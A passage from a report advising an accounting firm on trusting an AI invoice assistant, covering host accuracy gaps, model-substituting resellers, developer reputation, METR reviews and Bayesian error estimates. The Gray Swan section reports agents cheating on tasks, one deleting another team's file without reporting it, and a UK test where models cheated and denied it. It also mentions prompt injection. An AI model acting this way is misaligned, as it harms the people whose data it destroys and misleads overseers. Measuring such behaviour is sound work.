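| SiliconFlow | 98.96% | 99.77% |
| NovitaAI | 96.46% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.74% | 72.44% |
| DeepInfra | 86.91% | 100% |
| Together | 84.63% | 71.96% |
| Chutes | 83.05% | 96.70% |

DeepInfra made no format errors with one model but made them in about one call in eight with the other. AtlasCloud did much better than DeepInfra with that second model. So a host's good results with one model are poor evidence of how well it will run another.

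A model can format a tool call correctly but make it at the wrong moment, so Moonshot also measured how closely each host matched the official service on when to make one. Its score combines the share of the host's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. With K2-0905, the host Groq made no format errors but scored 69.52%, and Nebius scored 50.60%. Moonshot considers anything above 80% acceptable for that model. The official service averaged only about 84% when Moonshot reran it and compared it with itself, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic target.

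Moonshot competes with these hosts and used its own service as the standard, so it had an interest in the result. But it published the test program and half of the test requests, which lets others check its findings. The figures are a year old, and some hosts have probably fixed their problems since.

Such gaps can appear even when no host is cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a free program that many hosts use, and at first got far worse results than Moonshot's own service. According to Moonshot, one possible cause is the identifier attached to each tool call, which must follow a particular format for Kimi K2. If earlier messages contain badly formed identifiers, the model may repeat the mistake, and the call then fails. Moonshot's service corrects the identifiers before passing them to the model. A host that only downloaded the weights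 would lack this step, so some of the reliability that users credited to the model came from software that was not in the download.

Wrong settings are another cause. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a later post released with Kimi K2.6, Moonshot attributes many of the odd test scores that users reported to incorrect settings for how the model picks each word. It also reports finding widespread differences between its own service and the various hosts it tested. The post introduces a broader set of tests for hosts, including OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images on which the official service scores 91.0. An accounting firm whose seller uses this model could ask for the host's OCRBench score, since a much lower one would suggest that the host handles images badly.

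Storing the weights at lower precision can also affect the quality of a model's answers. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. Their combined quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100. The six endpoints that used lower precision scored on average 5.5 points below the others on a set of mathematics problems. A simple test of general knowledge showed no gap, so a customer who tried a few easy questions would not have noticed the difference. The paper gives two different figures for the largest gap on a harder mathematics exam, so its exact numbers need some caution. The hosts had labelled the six endpoints with terms such as "Turbo" or "FP8", which gave some disclosure to people who knew what the terms meant.

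#### Unofficial resellers

All of those hosts say what they run, but some other companies and individuals sell access to well-known private models without saying how they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs". The seller buys or otherwise obtains access to a model, then resells it, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't offer its service. The customer changes only one web address in their software. Their requests still name the same model, such as "gpt-5", but the reseller controls where each request goes.

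Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose published code used a language model through such an interface, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched other code for the same addresses and found 17 resellers that appeared in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

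They then audited three popular resellers in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each reseller, 24 endpoints in all, and put the same questions to the developers' official services. The most striking result was for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, which answered 83.82% of questions from American medical licensing exams correctly through the official service and about 37% through each reseller. On a test of legal reasoning, its score was 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers.

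One reseller, which the paper calls E, came much closer to the official services on mathematics and science. It averaged only 2.64 points below them and scored slightly higher with one model. A customer who tested E on those subjects could reasonably have concluded that it was sound, but on the medical and legal questions it averaged 15.71 points below the official services.

The models also responded differently to attempts to extract harmful content when accessed through resellers instead of the official services. Gemini-2.5-flash gave less harmful answers through the resellers, while GPT-5-mini sometimes gave more harmful ones. An error in either direction is a problem for a researcher who publishes safety results under a model's name.

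Zhang and colleagues tested which models were answering with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with those of known models, and reports the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but suspiciously weakly. At one reseller, GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. At two resellers, DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its ordinary chat model.

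Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is probabilistic evidence of which model is running and doesn't prove it. When they tested the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it gave the right verdict 96% of the time, wrongly flagging endpoints that served the advertised model in 3% of trials and missing substitutes in 5%. Different answers alone don't prove substitution either, since settings or faults could explain them. They draw no conclusion about anyone's intentions and don't extend their findings to the 14 resellers they didn't audit.

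The fingerprint may also have misidentified some models. In four of the eleven mismatches, it pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 where the reseller had sold GPT-5-mini. Resellers have little obvious reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered, so the test may have confused closely related models. At two resellers, the fingerprint identified GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, yet its score on a mathematics competition fell by less than eight points. GLM-4-9B is a far smaller and weaker model and could hardly have done that well. Those endpoints probably did differ from the official ones, because a separate statistical comparison also found differences in their answers, but the fingerprint may have named the wrong substitute.

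The fingerprint also missed the worst failure in the study. Gemini-2.5-flash was identified as the right model at all three resellers while answering most of the medical questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers switched off or cut short the real model's reasoning to save money. They can't confirm this, but if they're right, a customer could have the right model and still get less than half of the official accuracy. Identity checks therefore can't replace tests of the answers.

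Evidence about the resellers as businesses didn't help much in choosing among them. Only one of the 17 had a verifiable Chinese internet registration. It was one of the three that Zhang and colleagues audited, and four of its eight endpoints failed the fingerprint test, compared with two of eight at the unregistered reseller E. Higher prices didn't predict better accuracy either, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest effect. Some services now display badges for passing model verification, but these are also just the sellers' claims.

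Recognising a service of this kind is much easier than ranking one against another. Zhang and colleagues list what distinguishes a documented channel: the company discloses where requests go, has a registered legal identity, publishes terms and a privacy policy, operates only where the developer allows, and sends proper invoices. An accounting firm can check most of this in an hour. If a seller wants payment into a personal account and won't explain how it gets its access, the firm has good reason to go elsewhere, even if the first hundred totals are correct.

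### Who wrote the harness

The seller usually writes the harness, so the firm generally knows whom to ask about it. Finding out when the harness has changed is harder, and the product's name is a poor guide. For example, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026 and renamed Cursor Grok Build at the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Grok is also the name of SpaceX's own family of models.

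AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the editor kept Cursor's harness under the new name. SpaceX's separate coding tool for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, kept its familiar interface but now runs on Cursor's harness. Results that people collected with the editor may still apply, since the system is largely familiar. Results from the old terminal tool came from a different harness, though its users see the same screen as before.

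The new name also doesn't identify the model. Users of Grok Build can choose models from Anthropic, Google and others, so one person's experience with "Grok Build" may be with Claude and another's with Gemini. Anyone recording such a product's performance needs to note the selected model and the product's version number beside each result.

For the invoice assistant, the firm can ask the seller what instruction defines the total, what the software does to an image before the model receives it, and whether the seller publishes a list of changes. Sellers may keep their instructions secret because competitors could copy them, but they have less reason to withhold the date they last changed the instructions.

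### What the seller promises in the contract

A seller's emailed answer describes only the arrangement at the time. The firm also needs to know whether the seller may later change the model, the host or the harness, and whether it must tell anyone if it does. Advertising such as "powered by the latest models" may suggest that the seller plans to change the model regularly.

For the model, the most useful promise is to name the developer, pin the version and give notice before replacing it. For the host, it is to list the companies that receive the firm's documents and announce any additions. Business customers often ask for such a list for privacy reasons, and it may reveal the host even if the sales page doesn't. For the harness, it is reasonable to ask for notice of changes that affect how the assistant reads a total. A promise never to change anything would be unrealistic and probably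 unwelcome, since it would rule out repairs.

The seller can only promise what its own suppliers allow. OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026. AlternativeTo reports that the deadline has passed and access continues for now, with no new end date. A customer who had tested an OpenAI model in Cursor and come to rely on it could lose it because of a dispute between the two companies, however carefully Cursor had written the customer's contract. A customer can ask what happens to its subscription if the seller loses access to the model, and whether it can cancel without paying for the rest of the term.

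A customer who buys from an unofficial reseller can enforce almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that developers' terms forbid such reselling, so the developer owes the customer nothing and can close the reseller's account at any time. The reseller may be an anonymous individual with no published terms. Even with a respectable seller, a contract can only specify which model should be running, and the customer still has to find out whether it is. A contract also doesn't always settle who is legally responsible when a company puts its own name on another's system.

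### When a check fails

Many customers will not get an answer to every question. A small accounting firm has little bargaining power, and the company employee who answers its emails may not know which host the company uses. The firm's best response depends on which fact is missing.

| What the firm can't establish | What it loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | Published tests of the model, known faults, and any evidence from the developer's reputation | Rely on its own checks of totals, and avoid using a second assistant of unknown origin as an independent check |
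| Who runs the model | Any assurance about who receives the invoices, and any reason to think that scores from another host apply | Test through the exact service it will use, and withhold confidential documents until the seller names the host |
| Who wrote or changed the harness | The ability to tell whether a new kind of error comes from the model or from the instructions | Test the product as a whole and record its version and the date |
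| What the seller has promised | Any right to notice of a change | Treat each set of results as provisional and keep a way of reading invoices without the assistant |

A seller may have legitimate reasons for refusing to say who trained or runs its model, such as hiding its supplier's identity from competitors or staying free to switch when a better model appears. But without that information, a firm can't base its trust on a famous developer's reputation, even if the seller hints at one. It can use the seller's own reputation and the invoice totals it has checked itself. These may be enough to justify relying on the model to read typed invoices, but not to establish whether the host keeps copies of them.

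## Using a developer's reputation as a starting estimate

When the accounting firm starts using its invoice assistant, it has to decide how many totals to check before it has checked any. If the seller has named the developer, the firm can use what people know about that developer's other models and its conduct to make a rough first estimate of the error rate, which it should expect to revise. The estimate may be as informative as checking a few dozen invoices or less informative than checking one, depending mostly on how much the developer's models differ from each other.

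### What a reputation can contain

The most useful part of a developer's reputation is how its earlier models did on similar work. If the last few versions read invoices well, the next one probably will too, because companies tend to reuse their data, methods and staff. Developers reason this way about their own models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that the company hasn't detected. It bases this partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, but lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

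Users learn about earlier models' failures only if somebody reports them. A developer that publishes only its flattering results will appear to have better and more consistent models than it does. A developer's candour is therefore mainly evidence of how far users should believe its published record, and only indirectly evidence of how good its next model will be.

A developer's reputation is also easy to misread. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August report, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The disclosures are probably evidence of both carelessness and honesty. But ranking Anthropic below a competitor that disclosed nothing would be a mistake, since the competitor may have had the same lapses without disclosing them.

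Reputation also includes beliefs about a company's motives, which people infer from who controls it, how it earns money and what it gives up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument about this between Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety grounds, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed conduct that worried him, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

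Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of a company's motives than statements are, because a company that didn't care would be less likely to take them. But nothing on either list has much to do with reading invoices. It would be more relevant to know whether the developer depends on customers who process documents.

### What outside assessors add

Users can rely partly on outside reviews instead of a developer's word, because some companies now let outsiders examine their models and safety practices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews differ a lot in how much METR could see and how much it could publish.

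Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

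In November METR published the results of an assessment for which it had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

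Greater access therefore helped METR more than it helped its readers, who have to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence. Jacovi and colleagues would call this evaluation by proxy. METR did at least disclose that the redactions mattered to its conclusions and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

#### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out holding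 equity in the company. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Some critics doubt that assessors like these are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. An accounting firm may find this objection especially persuasive, since it couldn't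 audit a client on such terms.

The published reviews are some evidence against the idea that METR only endorses what Anthropic says. The October criticism and the November remark about the warning threshold were probably unwelcome to the company. But Gyges' point about authority still stands, because an assessor who can criticise a company can't necessarily make it change.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, which is a further problem even for a fully independent assessor. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Assessors do not yet have anything comparable to the accounting standards that financial auditors apply.

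An outside review is good evidence that somebody competent looked at the developer's claims, and some evidence about whether the developer exaggerates. METR was asking about catastrophes and automated research, so the accounting firm could not learn from its reviews whether the assistant misreads one total in twenty or one in two thousand. The reviews matter more to a customer who plans to let an agent act unsupervised on its computers, because hidden misalignment could do real damage there.

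#### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

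The index measures disclosure, not quality, so a developer could score highly by publishing everything about a poor model. A high score does mean that a customer has more information to use. The accounting firm might use the scores to decide which developers' documentation is worth reading, and then look there for results on scanned documents. A low score is a reason to give the developer's own claims less weight, but it doesn't justify predicting a particular error rate.

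### How people use reputation

Experiments suggest that people use reputation and keep using it when they have more direct evidence. In an online study reported in *Two Routes to Trust Calibration* (2019), Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 people to a car that drives itself under certain conditions. They had sorted six car brands by reputation into below-average, average and above-average groups. Each participant learned the car's brand and read a one-page report of an imaginary test that found the system's reliability to be either low or high. The researchers measured trust three times.

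Both the brand and the reliability information influenced trust. Kraus and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high on it relied more on the test report than people who scored low. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people who think hard about a message weigh its content, while others depend more on quick cues such as a familiar name.

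Kraus and colleagues studied information that people receive before using a system. Using the brand at that stage can be reasonable, since one page of test results can't cover everything a car might do. But it can lead to double counting. Suppose a manager tells staff that the invoice assistant got 97 of 100 test totals right and that a famous developer made it. The developer's skill already contributed to that score, so staff who raise their estimate because of the name may be counting that skill twice. Two of the study's four authors worked at the carmaker BMW, which presumably has an interest in how brands affect trust.

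Reputation can also spread between products that have little in common. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, had people carry out a simulated flight task while monitoring several gauges with the help of automated aids, some more reliable than others. The results fitted system-wide trust, where people merge their experience of all the aids, better than component-specific trust, where they rely more on the better aids. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable ones beside it.

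The same thing could easily happen in the accounting firm. A clerk who uses the developer's chatbot at home and finds that it invents facts about football may start checking typed invoices, which the assistant reads almost perfectly. A clerk who is impressed by the chatbot's prose may stop checking handwritten invoices, which the assistant reads less reliably. In both cases, the clerk's trust lacks the functional specificity that Lee and See ask for.

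#### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

A developer's reputation may come from outside the company. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed people in mainland China between February and April 2025 about ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. They kept 405 valid responses out of 476. All respondents had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months, and the sample leaned towards young students. They rated both models on five-point scales for cognitive trust (a judgement of competence and reliability) and affective trust (closer to an emotional bond).

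DeepSeek scored slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50, an effect size of 0.13 standard deviations) and clearly higher on affective trust (3.44 against 3.18, an effect size of 0.38). By the usual conventions, the first effect is very small and the second is small to medium.

The researchers then compared people with different levels of "institutional trust". They used the term for trust in the government and its AI policies, whereas this report uses it for trust in the organisation behind a system. The table shows the average ratings they estimated for people one standard deviation below and above the mean.

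| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People who trusted the government more also trusted both models more, but the difference was larger for DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues conclude that confidence in a country's institutions carries over to its AI products. The survey took place at one time and didn't experimentally vary trust in government, so it can't rule out other explanations. For example, people who rate their government highly may prefer domestic products of all kinds.

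Nobody checked the models' answers, so the study doesn't show whose trust was better calibrated. But the two models' real error rates didn't depend on the user's opinion of the government. Huang and colleagues also mention that people in China often reach foreign models through "mirror" services. Given what Zhang and colleagues found about unofficial resellers, some participants who rated ChatGPT may have been using a different model.

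### Turning reputation into a number

A firm can make its use of reputation more disciplined by writing down what the reputation implies before it starts checking totals. It needs two figures for the developer's earlier models on a similar task: the average error rate, m, and the variance of the error rates, v, which measures how far the models differ from each other. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The weight of the reputation, measured in checked outputs, is then

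**m(1 − m)/v − 1**

If a developer's earlier models all had nearly the same error rate, v is small and the weight is large, because knowing who made the model helps the firm a lot in estimating its error rate. The more the earlier error rates varied, the larger v is and the less the developer's name helps.

Suppose the firm finds comparable results for five earlier models from its developer, with error rates of 1.0%, 1.1%, 2.6%, 5.1% and 10.2%. These figures are invented. Their mean is 4% and their standard deviation is 3.84 percentage points, so m is 0.04 and v is 0.0384 squared, or about 0.00147. The top of the fraction is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Dividing by v gives about 26, and subtracting 1 leaves about 25. The developer's reputation therefore counts for as much as 25 invoices that the firm has checked itself, of which one (4%) was wrong.

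#### The Beta distribution

Statisticians write this estimate as Beta(1,24). A Beta distribution spreads belief over every possible error rate from 0 to 100%. The two numbers determine its shape and can be thought of as imaginary counts of answers, here 1 wrong and 24 right. Larger counts in the same proportion would give the same average but concentrate belief more tightly around it.

The formula comes from the mean and variance of this distribution. If the two counts are a and b, the mean m is a/(a + b), and the variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Solving the variance equation for a + b gives the number of observations.

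Beta(1,24) is a lopsided distribution. The firm would think the true error rate about equally likely to be above or below 2.8%, but there is also about an 8% chance that it is over 10%. That small chance of a bad model pulls the average up to 4%, above the 2.8% midpoint. With 2,000 invoices a month, an error rate of 4% would mean 80 wrong totals and a rate of 10% would mean 200, so a manager who looks only at the average could underestimate how many errors there might be.

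Writing the estimate as counts also lets the firm easily combine it with its own test results, by adding real checked totals to the imaginary ones. Twenty-five real checks would have the same weight as everything the firm knew about the developer. The firm receives far more invoices than that in a day, so for a task this easy to check, reputation matters mainly at the beginning.

#### How fragile the number is

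The figure of 25 is less exact than it looks. If the developer had not published the result for its worst model, the firm would have seen only the other four, whose error rates average 2.45% with a standard deviation of 1.91 points. The reputation would then have counted as about 64 observations instead of 25. The missing result would have made the firm more optimistic and much more confident, so candour matters even to a user who cares only about accuracy.

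Chance variation in the test results has the opposite effect. If each of the five models had read only 100 invoices, their measured error rates would differ somewhat even if the models were equally good. Removing the variance due to chance would raise the weight from 25 to about 34.

The results may also come from a different task. Developers rarely publish error rates for reading invoice totals, so a firm would usually have to use results from a general test of reading text in images, perhaps run through a different host and harness. The firm should allow for this by assuming a larger spread. Doubling the standard deviation to 7.68 points would cut the starting estimate's weight from 25 observations to between five and six. There's no exact rule for how much to add, and two sensible people could choose quite different figures, but they would be able to see where they disagree.

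### When a developer's models differ too much

The formula can also show that a developer's famous name is almost useless as a basis for a starting estimate. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

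Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Treated as a sample of two, these rates have a mean of 35.4% and a variance of about 0.150. The weight is (0.354 × 0.646)/0.150 − 1, or roughly 0.5. A customer who knew only that Google had made an agent would therefore have the equivalent of half an observation about how often it cheats, which is less than they would learn from watching it do one task.

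This example deliberately pairs two sharply contrasting models, from different generations and classes. Google's name would probably have been more informative for a random selection of its models. Other pairs from the same test produce very different results.

| Models compared | Share of runs with cheating | Approximate weight of the developer's name, in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0% and 62.8% | 0.5 |
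| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1% and 14.1% | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 2,090 |

The last figure is absurd. OpenAI released the two GPT-6.2 models on the same day, and they presumably share much of their training, so their similarity is poor evidence about what the company will release next year. The measurements also aren't precise enough to support the figure. Faisal reports a confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, far wider than the gap between the two OpenAI models. Any two results would be too few to estimate a variance with confidence.

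The estimate therefore depends largely on which of the developer's models the customer includes. A customer considering a new Gemini 4 model should give more weight to other Gemini 4 models than to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a customer considering a small, cheap model should look at the developer's other small, cheap models. But each restriction leaves fewer results to average. The customer should also choose the models before looking at their scores, since it is easy to find a reason to exclude one that scored badly.

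The task matters as much as the model generation. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An invoice assistant that opens files from strangers is exposed to this attack, so a firm that avoided Google because of the cheating results might get an assistant that is easier to trick. Neither test measures how accurately a model reads the total on an invoice.

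Even a developer whose models are very good on average can't guarantee that any particular model will be. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Gray Swan's own reputation also matters. The company pays for its public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the test harder for developers to train for but also harder for outsiders to check.

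## Testing the model on one's own tasks

The accounting firm's starting estimate, based on the developer's reputation, carries only as much weight as 25 checked invoices. The firm's own results can soon outweigh it if staff collect them in a way that would reveal the assistant's mistakes.

### How to run the test

The firm can number last month's invoices and have a spreadsheet pick 200 at random. If staff chose them by hand, they might pick tidy ones, which would make the assistant look better than it is, or ones that had already caused trouble, which would make it look worse. The seller's sample invoices are no substitute, because the seller chose them.

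Someone then has to establish the correct total for each invoice without seeing the assistant's answer. Two employees could each type in the totals and recheck any invoice on which they disagree. They need to agree beforehand on what counts as the total, such as whether it includes tax and whether to subtract a deposit. No one should compare the assistant's figures with theirs until they have finished.

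The firm should count errors by severity, using categories it chooses before seeing the results. Reading 1,200.00 as 1,200.10 and reading it as 120,000 are both errors, but only the second could empty a client's bank account. Giving the total before tax falls in between. Blank answers need their own category, because a clerk will notice a blank and fill it in, while a plausible wrong figure may go straight into the books.

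Staff should test the product the way they normally use it, through the same upload page and in batches of the usual size. They should write down the date, the product's version number, the settings, and the names of the model and host if they know them. They should also send some invoices through twice, since a model can give different answers to the same request. If the totals often differ between runs, one correct reading of an invoice doesn't show that the assistant can read it reliably.

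A random sample may include few of the invoices that cause trouble. If a tenth of the firm's 2,000 monthly invoices are photographs, a random 200 will contain only about 20 of them. The firm could instead check 100 typed invoices and 100 photographs. If it finds 1 error among the typed invoices and 12 among the photographs, the sample's error rate is 13 in 200, or 6.5%. That is too high for the whole month, because photographs make up half the sample but only a tenth of the invoices. An error rate of 1% on 1,800 typed invoices and 12% on 200 photographs comes to 18 + 24 = 42 wrong totals a month, or 2.1%. The separate rates are more useful than the overall one because the firm can use them to decide which invoices to check.

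### Combining the results with the starting estimate

The firm's starting estimate was Beta(1,24), which stands for 1 imaginary wrong answer and 24 right ones. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the standard rule for updating such an estimate. If the starting estimate is Beta(a, b) and the user finds r errors in n checks, the new estimate is

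**Beta(a + r, b + n − r)**

Suppose a clerk checks ten random invoices and finds no errors. Adding ten right answers gives Beta(1,34), with a mean of 1/35, or 2.9%. If the firm instead checks 200 invoices and finds 4 errors, adding 4 wrong answers and 196 right ones gives Beta(5,220), with a mean of 5/225, or 2.2%.

Reputation accounts for 25 of the 35 observations behind the first figure but only 25 of the 225 behind the second. The table shows the effect by adding a second developer, whose earlier models made twice as many errors but whose reputation carries the same weight.

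| Evidence so far | Earlier models averaged 4% errors | Earlier models averaged 8% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 checks, no errors | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 200 checks, 4 errors | 2.2% | 2.7% |

After ten clean checks, the firm would still expect twice as many errors from the second developer's model. After 200 checks with identical results, the two estimates would differ by less than half a percentage point, so a week spent investigating the developers would have gained the firm very little.

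Winkler and colleagues show that the starting estimate matters most when a user hasn't yet seen a failure. After ten clean checks, someone who began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely could be 95% sure only that the true rate was no higher than 23.8%. For the firm that began with Beta(1,24), that limit would be 8.4%. Starting with no opinion means taking seriously the possibility that a commercial invoice reader gets most totals wrong, even though it can sound more objective.

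Even 200 checks leave a fairly wide range. Under Beta(5,220), the true error rate has about a 90% chance of being between 0.9% and 4.0%, or 18 to 80 wrong totals a month. If the firm would treat typed invoices the same way at either end of that range, it can stop testing. If not, it needs many more checks, since halving the width takes roughly four times as many.

### What a clean record can prove

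Some failures are so rare or so serious that the firm hopes never to see one. If n independent checks turn up no failures, the firm can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from the chance that all n checks come out right, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

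Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. They wanted surgeons to remember it when reading reports of zero complications, or when none of their own operations had yet ended in disaster. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

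If the accounting firm checks 300 invoices and finds no errors, it can conclude that the error rate is below about 1%. It would need 30,000 error-free invoices to conclude that the rate is below one in 10,000. Suppose the assistant turns 1,200 into 120,000 once in every 10,000 invoices. At 24,000 invoices a year, the firm would have two or three of these errors annually, but a test of 200 invoices would miss the problem 98% of the time. To rule out that rate, the firm would have to check every invoice for 15 months without finding such an error, and the assistant would save no work during that time.

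A developer's reputation barely reduces the testing the firm needs to do. For a starting estimate of the form Beta(1, b), Winkler and colleagues give the limit as about 3/(n + b). If b is 24, the firm would need 29,976 clean invoices instead of 30,000. Beta(1, 24) also covers errors of every kind, so the firm would need a separate estimate for severe errors, and developers seldom publish the figures needed to make one.

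The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability, according to a textbook summary, O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Three hundred invoices from one supplier that always uses the same template are hardly independent, since an assistant that can read one can probably read them all. An unannounced update can also change the probability partway through the count.

A user's own record therefore can't rule out rare, severe failures. The firm can look for them by making up difficult invoices, with smudged decimal points, two currencies or a credit note on the second page. If the assistant fails on one, the firm has found a weakness that a thousand ordinary invoices might not have revealed. But even if the assistant passes them all, the firm still doesn't know how often it fails in normal use. The firm has to rely on what the seller has seen across all its customers to learn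 that.

#### Upper limits and best guesses

The limit of 3/n is pessimistic, and using it as a best guess can lead people to underestimate a danger. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem because of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. An experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when Casey became the first baby to test positive. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms. If the false-alarm rate was zero, as it had been so far, she certainly had it. If the rate was 3 in 13,000, her chance was under 2%. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with what medical experts knew about the test and estimated her chance at about 5%, more than twice what the 3/n limit implied.

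The firm could make the same mistake if its assistant also flagged invoices that looked fraudulent. Staff who assumed the highest plausible rate of false alarms would persuade themselves to ignore a correct warning. The mean of the estimate is the right figure for predicting how many errors or false alarms to expect, and the upper limit is useful for planning for a bad outcome.

### Whether people learn from experience

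Most people who use an AI system form an impression of it as they go along, and few systematically record its errors. Experiments have examined how well people judge a system this way.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust in it. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. In the first experiment, 1,994 people used models that made identical predictions. Some heard that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others heard nothing about its accuracy. After 20 predictions, each person saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

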